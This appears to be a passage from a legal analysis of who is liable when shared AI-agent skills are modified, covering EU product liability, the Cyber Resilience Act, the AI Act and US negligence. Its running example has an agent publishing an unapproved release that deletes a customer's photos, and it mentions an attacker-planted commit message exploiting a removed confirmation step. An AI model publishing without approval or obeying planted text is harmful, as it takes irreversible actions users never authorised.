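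Unpaid volunteers can still do harm, so it is reasonable to expect them not to publish something they know to be dangerous, not to claim tests they haven't run, and to say when they have stopped maintaining a skill. If they learn of a serious flaw they can't repair, they can add a one-line warning at the top of SKILL.md in a few minutes. Companies that need repairs within a guaranteed time should pay for that service.

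Several ways of paying maintainers already exist. GitHub Sponsors lets users and companies send them money, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has paid for work on widely used open-source software since 2022. The company Tidelift has paid maintainers who agree to follow set security practices. But donations tend to go to well-known projects, and payment for specific work creates deadlines that some volunteers don't want.

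Registries and harness vendors could help without taking up the maintainer's time by running the tests, sorting incoming reports, or providing a second reviewer for releases. If 300 runs per skill cost $60, testing the 1,000 most copied skills once would cost $60,000. Retesting each skill after each of nine changes would cost another $540,000, not including the cost of investigating failures. A large vendor could afford this, though it is far beyond a volunteer's means, and every deployer using those exact versions could use the results.

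Help with testing doesn't determine who controls the project. A vendor that pays for tests may want a say in what the skill does, and the maintainer should be free to refuse both the money and the vendor's input. If the maintainer refuses, the vendor can still test the public version, publish the results with that version's hash, and maintain its own fork, for which it is responsible.

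## What the law says about modified agents

Modified agents fall under laws that legislators wrote for products, computer programs and AI systems, so lawyers have to fit shared skills into these older categories. Suppose a hobbyist forks the library that contains `release-notes`, deletes the skill's confirmation step and puts the fork on GitHub for free. A company then copies the edited skill into a release agent that it sells in the European Union and the United States. The company's harness doesn't ask for approval either.

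One customer uses the agent to work on a photo-album program in their spare time. The agent publishes an unfinished version without asking, and the customer's home computer installs it automatically. The new version deletes ten years of family photographs, and a data-recovery firm charges $2,000 to restore them.

The answer in the EU depends partly on dates, because several laws are still coming into effect in December 2026:

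| EU rules | When they start to apply |
|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Late 2027 or 2028 |

### Software as a product in the EU

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even when they were not careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules, partly because it was unclear what counted as a "product" under them. EU countries must put the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date,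 according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still govern older products.

The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether customers install it or use it online, but that information and "the mere source code of software" are not.

A skill doesn't fit neatly into these categories. `run_tests.sh` is a program, but SKILL.md is prose, like a manual, except that an agent acts on it. The directive doesn't address this kind of text. This gap matters most to someone who sells a skill on its own. It matters less to the customer in this case, who can treat the whole agent as the product and the skill as a component, because a component can be any item, "whether tangible or intangible".

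### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use it, whether it can learn after the sale, and how other products likely to be used with it may affect it. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the company couldn't avoid liability just by warning about unapproved releases in its manual.

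The customer would argue that people expect a release agent to ask before it publishes. The company would reply that it sells unattended publishing. The upstream version of `release-notes` does ask, which helps the customer, but the existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect.

Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for only three kinds of damage: death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. The family photographs qualify, but a photographer's client pictures would not, nor would a mixed collection used partly for work. If the customer had a free backup, there would probably be no financial loss to compensate.

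Privacy violations don't qualify on their own, so the person whose email reached a public website through `support-digest` and `site-news` would have to rely on other law, such as the EU's data protection rules.

The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence it must disclose, if the agent breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, without explaining how the model works. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it will struggle to do so without a record of which version of the skill was running.

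### Component makers and free software

As the agent's manufacturer, the company is liable for defective components it builds in. It can't reduce what it owes the customer by pointing out that the hobbyist wrote the dangerous edit. A court may reduce the payment if the customer was also at fault, for example by ignoring an update that would have restored the confirmation step.

The hobbyist is treated differently because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing a skill on an open repository doesn't by itself count as commercial. According to the preamble, when a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim from the manufacturer but not from the software's author.

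A free skill can still be commercial. A company that gives away a skill to attract customers may be acting commercially, and so may an author who takes users' personal data in return, unless the author uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The directive doesn't mention donations, but the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't treat accepting them as commercial if there is no intention to make a profit. A court might take the same approach to a hobbyist with a few sponsors on GitHub.

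If the hobbyist sold the skill to the company for $5, the directive could make both of them liable, and the customer could claim the full amount from either. A small software maker can partly protect itself by getting the company to agree in advance not to recover the money from it, but that agreement doesn't limit the customer's rights.

A registry that distributes products commercially is liable only if the injured person can't identify a liable business in the EU and the registry fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. An online platform is liable on the same terms, but only if consumers can buy through it and would reasonably think that the platform, or someone under its control, was supplying the product.

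### Skills that customers install themselves

The company's position is stronger if it sells only a harness and the customer adds the hobbyist's skill. Under the directive, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a component merely by making it possible to install one, recommending certain brands or not forbidding others.

The preamble also gives an example that points the other way. A maker that sells a smart television as including a video app is liable for defects in the app, even though the customer downloads it later from another company. A harness advertised as coming with thousands of ready-made skills is arguably similar, unlike one that can merely open any folder of skills. Labels such as Anthropic's "Verified" fall between the two, and courts have not had a chance to decide such cases under the new directive.

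Even when the skill is outside the company's control, the harness may be defective. A court can consider how the harness foreseeably works with other products. If the harness showed an approval prompt but ran the command before the user answered, the company couldn't blame the skill for that defect.

### When an edit makes someone the manufacturer

Suppose the company's agent does ask for approval, and a consultancy removes that safeguard without the company's permission and resells the agent. The consultancy becomes liable as a manufacturer if its change is a substantial modification. Courts look first to the relevant product safety rules for a definition. If those set no threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

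- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Removing the safeguard clearly increases the risk. Whether it changes the agent's performance or purpose is debatable, since the agent still publishes releases but no longer waits for permission. Under the preamble's looser test, a change to the product's risk profile is enough. The customer's lawyers would probably rely on the preamble, and the consultancy's lawyers would reply that only the directive's articles are binding.

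The consultancy escapes liability if it can prove that the harm came from a part of the product that its edit didn't affect. This defence is close to the rule that modifiers should be liable only for the risk they add, but it is hard to apply to an agent, because editing one instruction can affect how the model follows another. Someone who only fixes a spelling mistake faces less risk of liability, because the directive creates none for repairs that aren't substantial modifications.

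Manufacturers also remain liable for defects introduced by their own later updates, and for failing to supply safety updates within their control. If the maintainer fixes `run_tests.sh` and the agent needs that fix to stay safe, but the company never passes it on, the company can't defend itself by showing that the agent was not defective when sold.

### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to prevent and fix security flaws, whereas the product liability rules deal with compensation after harm. According to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, the Act's first duties start in September 2026 and it comes into full force in December 2027.

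The company must therefore already report severe security incidents and any flaw in its agent that it learns attackers are exploiting. For an exploited flaw, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. An unapproved release caused by a badly edited skill may be neither. If an attacker had planted a commit message that exploited the missing confirmation step, the company would probably have to report it.

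The main duties, which start in December 2027, apply more directly to copied skills. A manufacturer must take due care when it builds in other people's components, including free ones. If it discovers a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. That could help with forks, whose owners often keep their improvements to themselves.

Manufacturers must also keep a machine-readable list of components, but it only has to cover the top level of dependencies. For `windows-95-web-designer`, the list could name the three skills it reuses and omit all the packages those skills depend on, so a company that wants to know what its agent runs would need a longer list.

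SKILL.md may fall outside the Act, which defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". BCLP reads this broadly, as covering all code that instructs a computer, but the instructions in SKILL.md are written in English. A narrow reading would exclude much of the text that can make a skill dangerous, although the finished agent would still have to meet the Act's security requirements.

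The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards. These are organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use, such as a foundation behind a popular harness. According to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, a steward is an organisation other than a manufacturer, and it must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting. Stewards must also cooperate with the authorities and have limited reporting duties, but they don't face fines under the Act.

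The hobbyist is neither a steward, because a steward must be a legal entity, nor a manufacturer, because they don't supply the skill commercially. The company has to do the security work alone. If the company neglects a mandatory duty meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the customer can also use that failure to have the product presumed defective under the Product Liability Directive.

### Whether a harness edit falls under the AI Act

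The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems built with them. Editing a harness or skill does not change the model's weights, but it can change the system considerably.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act itself doesn't settle who must comply when someone modifies a general-purpose model. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on such models in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if

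compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

Rewriting SKILL.md or forking a harness involves no training, so the left side is zero in both cases. The guidelines don't bind courts, but it is hard to see how a court could treat an edited text file as a new model.

The threshold is easy to apply but a poor guide to whether an edit affects safety. In chemistry tests by Lee and colleagues, harnesses made models more harmful without any training.

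Article 25 applies to systems, and an edit can fall under it without changing the weights. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes this year's amendments, someone takes on the duties of the provider of a high-risk system if they:

- put their name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modify such a system, and it remains high-risk
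- change the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

The company's release agent isn't high-risk, so the customer's case doesn't fall under Article 25. But recruitment is a high-risk area. If the company added a skill for ranking job applicants to another firm's general-purpose agent and sold the result for that purpose, it could become the provider of a high-risk system even without changing the model.

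The law is less clear about a hobbyist who only publishes the ranking skill. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the main actors into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and the author of a shared skill doesn't clearly fit any of these groups. Legal obligations would more naturally fall on the company that integrates the skill, because it changes the purpose of a working system, while the hobbyist supplies a text file.

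Splitting the work between several skills probably wouldn't avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* says the Commission's draft guidelines cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that further guidelines, on substantial modification and responsibilities along the value chain, are still in preparation.

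The original provider of a modified system stops being responsible for that specific system under the AI Act, but it must help the new provider. Under amendments in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a harness vendor could avoid much of this work by adding one sentence to its terms.

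The provider of a high-risk system must also make written agreements with its suppliers about the information and help it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that builds in a stranger's open-source skill therefore has no right under this rule to ask how the skill's author tested it.

The Digital Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules. CERRE reports that legislators settled on fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists the proposed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

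### Negligence in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Product Liability Directive, so the customer would mainly rely on state law. To win a negligence claim, they would have to show that the company owed them reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that the failure caused a loss that the law compensates.

Courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

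B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the agent has 1,000 customers and each has a one in 500 chance per year of losing $2,000. The expected loss is $4,000 a year (1,000 × 0.002 × $2,000). Someone at the company could have read the skill and restored the question in less than an hour, so leaving it out looks careless.

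Real cases are less clear because nobody knows P in advance, and there is little established practice for reviewing skills. The customer's lawyers could cite the official advice to keep a list of approved tools and check those tools regularly, although that advice doesn't bind the company.

The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as property damage. Someone who was physically injured would have a much easier argument on this point than someone who lost files.

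The United States has no general exclusion for free software, so the hobbyist could in principle face a negligence claim. The customer would have to persuade a court that the hobbyist, who posted a free text file, owed a duty of care to the customers of a company the hobbyist had never heard of. The hobbyist would also argue that the company could have read the edit before selling it. Someone who deliberately hid malicious code in the skill would have a far weaker defence.

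### Whether software is a product in the United States

Under strict product liability, a commercial seller can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care. This rule generally doesn't apply to the hobbyist, but it could apply to the company if its agent is a product. Lawyers differ on how far courts have accepted that AI is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes recent cases as beginning to treat AI systems as products, citing *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed. That ruling didn't establish that the chatbot was defective. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the future of such claims as uncertain.

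An older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), is closer to the problem of SKILL.md. People became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. The court distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools, and suggested that software might also be different. A company could compare a skill to the book because it consists of written advice, while the customer would compare it to a chart because the agent acts on the text without anyone exercising judgement. The customer seems to have the better argument when the skill is part of an agent on sale, and the company when someone merely posts the text.

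There are still few decisions about agents, and lawyers rely heavily on chatbot cases. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* discusses Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case is useful against a company that blames its agent, but it doesn't bind American courts, and it didn't involve a chatbot modified with a third-party skill.

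### What a disclaimer can exclude

The company's terms might limit its liability to $100, as some of OpenAI's developer terms do. The Product Liability Directive doesn't let a contract limit what the company owes an injured person, so an EU customer could still claim the whole $2,000.

An American customer has less protection. Sellers can usually exclude implied promises about quality with words such as "as is", and can often limit what a buyer recovers for financial loss. Courts enforce these terms more readily between businesses than against injured consumers. A contract doesn't normally bind someone who never agreed to it, such as a stranger who installed the faulty photo program.

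Disclaimers also affect claims between the company and the hobbyist. If the skill has an MIT License, the company accepted it "as is", so it would have difficulty recovering its losses from the hobbyist. To reduce its risk, the company can check the skill, refuse to use it or pay someone to support it.

### Bills before the US Congress

Several pending bills would change these rules, but none was law as of early December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

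The AI LEAD Act deals most directly with modification. It would classify AI systems as products and allow claims for defective design and failure to warn. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and able to pay.

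A harness that invites users to add their own skills arguably authorises ordinary skill edits, even dangerous ones. The bill text from the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as someone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for a third party. A hobbyist who runs an edited skill would fit this definition, but one who only posts it might not.

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would require safety standards and government testing for the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability rule might not help the customer who lost the photographs, because the customer was using the agent and the model followed the skill it was given. Strangers who installed the faulty photo program would have a better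 claim to be third parties, but the model's developer could still argue that the skill caused the release.

Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. Its sponsors describe it as a floor that leaves states free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. The definition of risk in the July text of her other bill, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), excluded some harm from a model combined with other software, depending on the model's role in that harm. Trahan has since revised that bill, but any law on agents will need a rule for deciding when the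 added software, rather than the model, is to blame.

People also disagree about whether more liability is the right approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts ordinary liability, which deters harm and compensates victims, with immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits. Immunity could make companies more open about their failures. But an immunity law would need to exclude later versions unless someone has shown that the audit still applies to them. Otherwise a company could pass an audit with the confirmation step in place, then delete that step and keep its immunity.

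MultiState describes bills in Illinois and New York that would treat AI as a product, and proposals elsewhere for developers and deployers to share liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* describes a Senate discussion draft that would create new federal liabilities but override state AI regulation. Companies that sell agents nationally might prefer a single set of rules, but injured people in some states could lose stronger protection.

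### Small changes to the case

A few different facts could change who pays for the lost data:

| Changed fact | EU Product Liability Directive | US law |
|---|---|---|
| The hobbyist sells the skill to the company | The customer may be able to claim from either of them | A claim against the hobbyist becomes easier |
| The lost files are a business's order records | The directive doesn't cover the loss | The contract and its limits largely decide the claim |
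| The customer adds the skill to the company's harness | The company is liable if the harness is defective or the company presented the skill as part of it | The company can argue that it didn't supply the dangerous part |
| The customer approves the release without reading the request | A court may reduce or refuse compensation | Many states reduce compensation for the customer's share of the fault |

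The business customer has the most to arrange in advance, because it can't claim under the directive in the EU and a low liability cap in the contract may leave it with little compensation in either place. Before it lets the agent publish, it can ask the company for a higher cap, a record of the exact skills in the agent, and notice before any of them changes.
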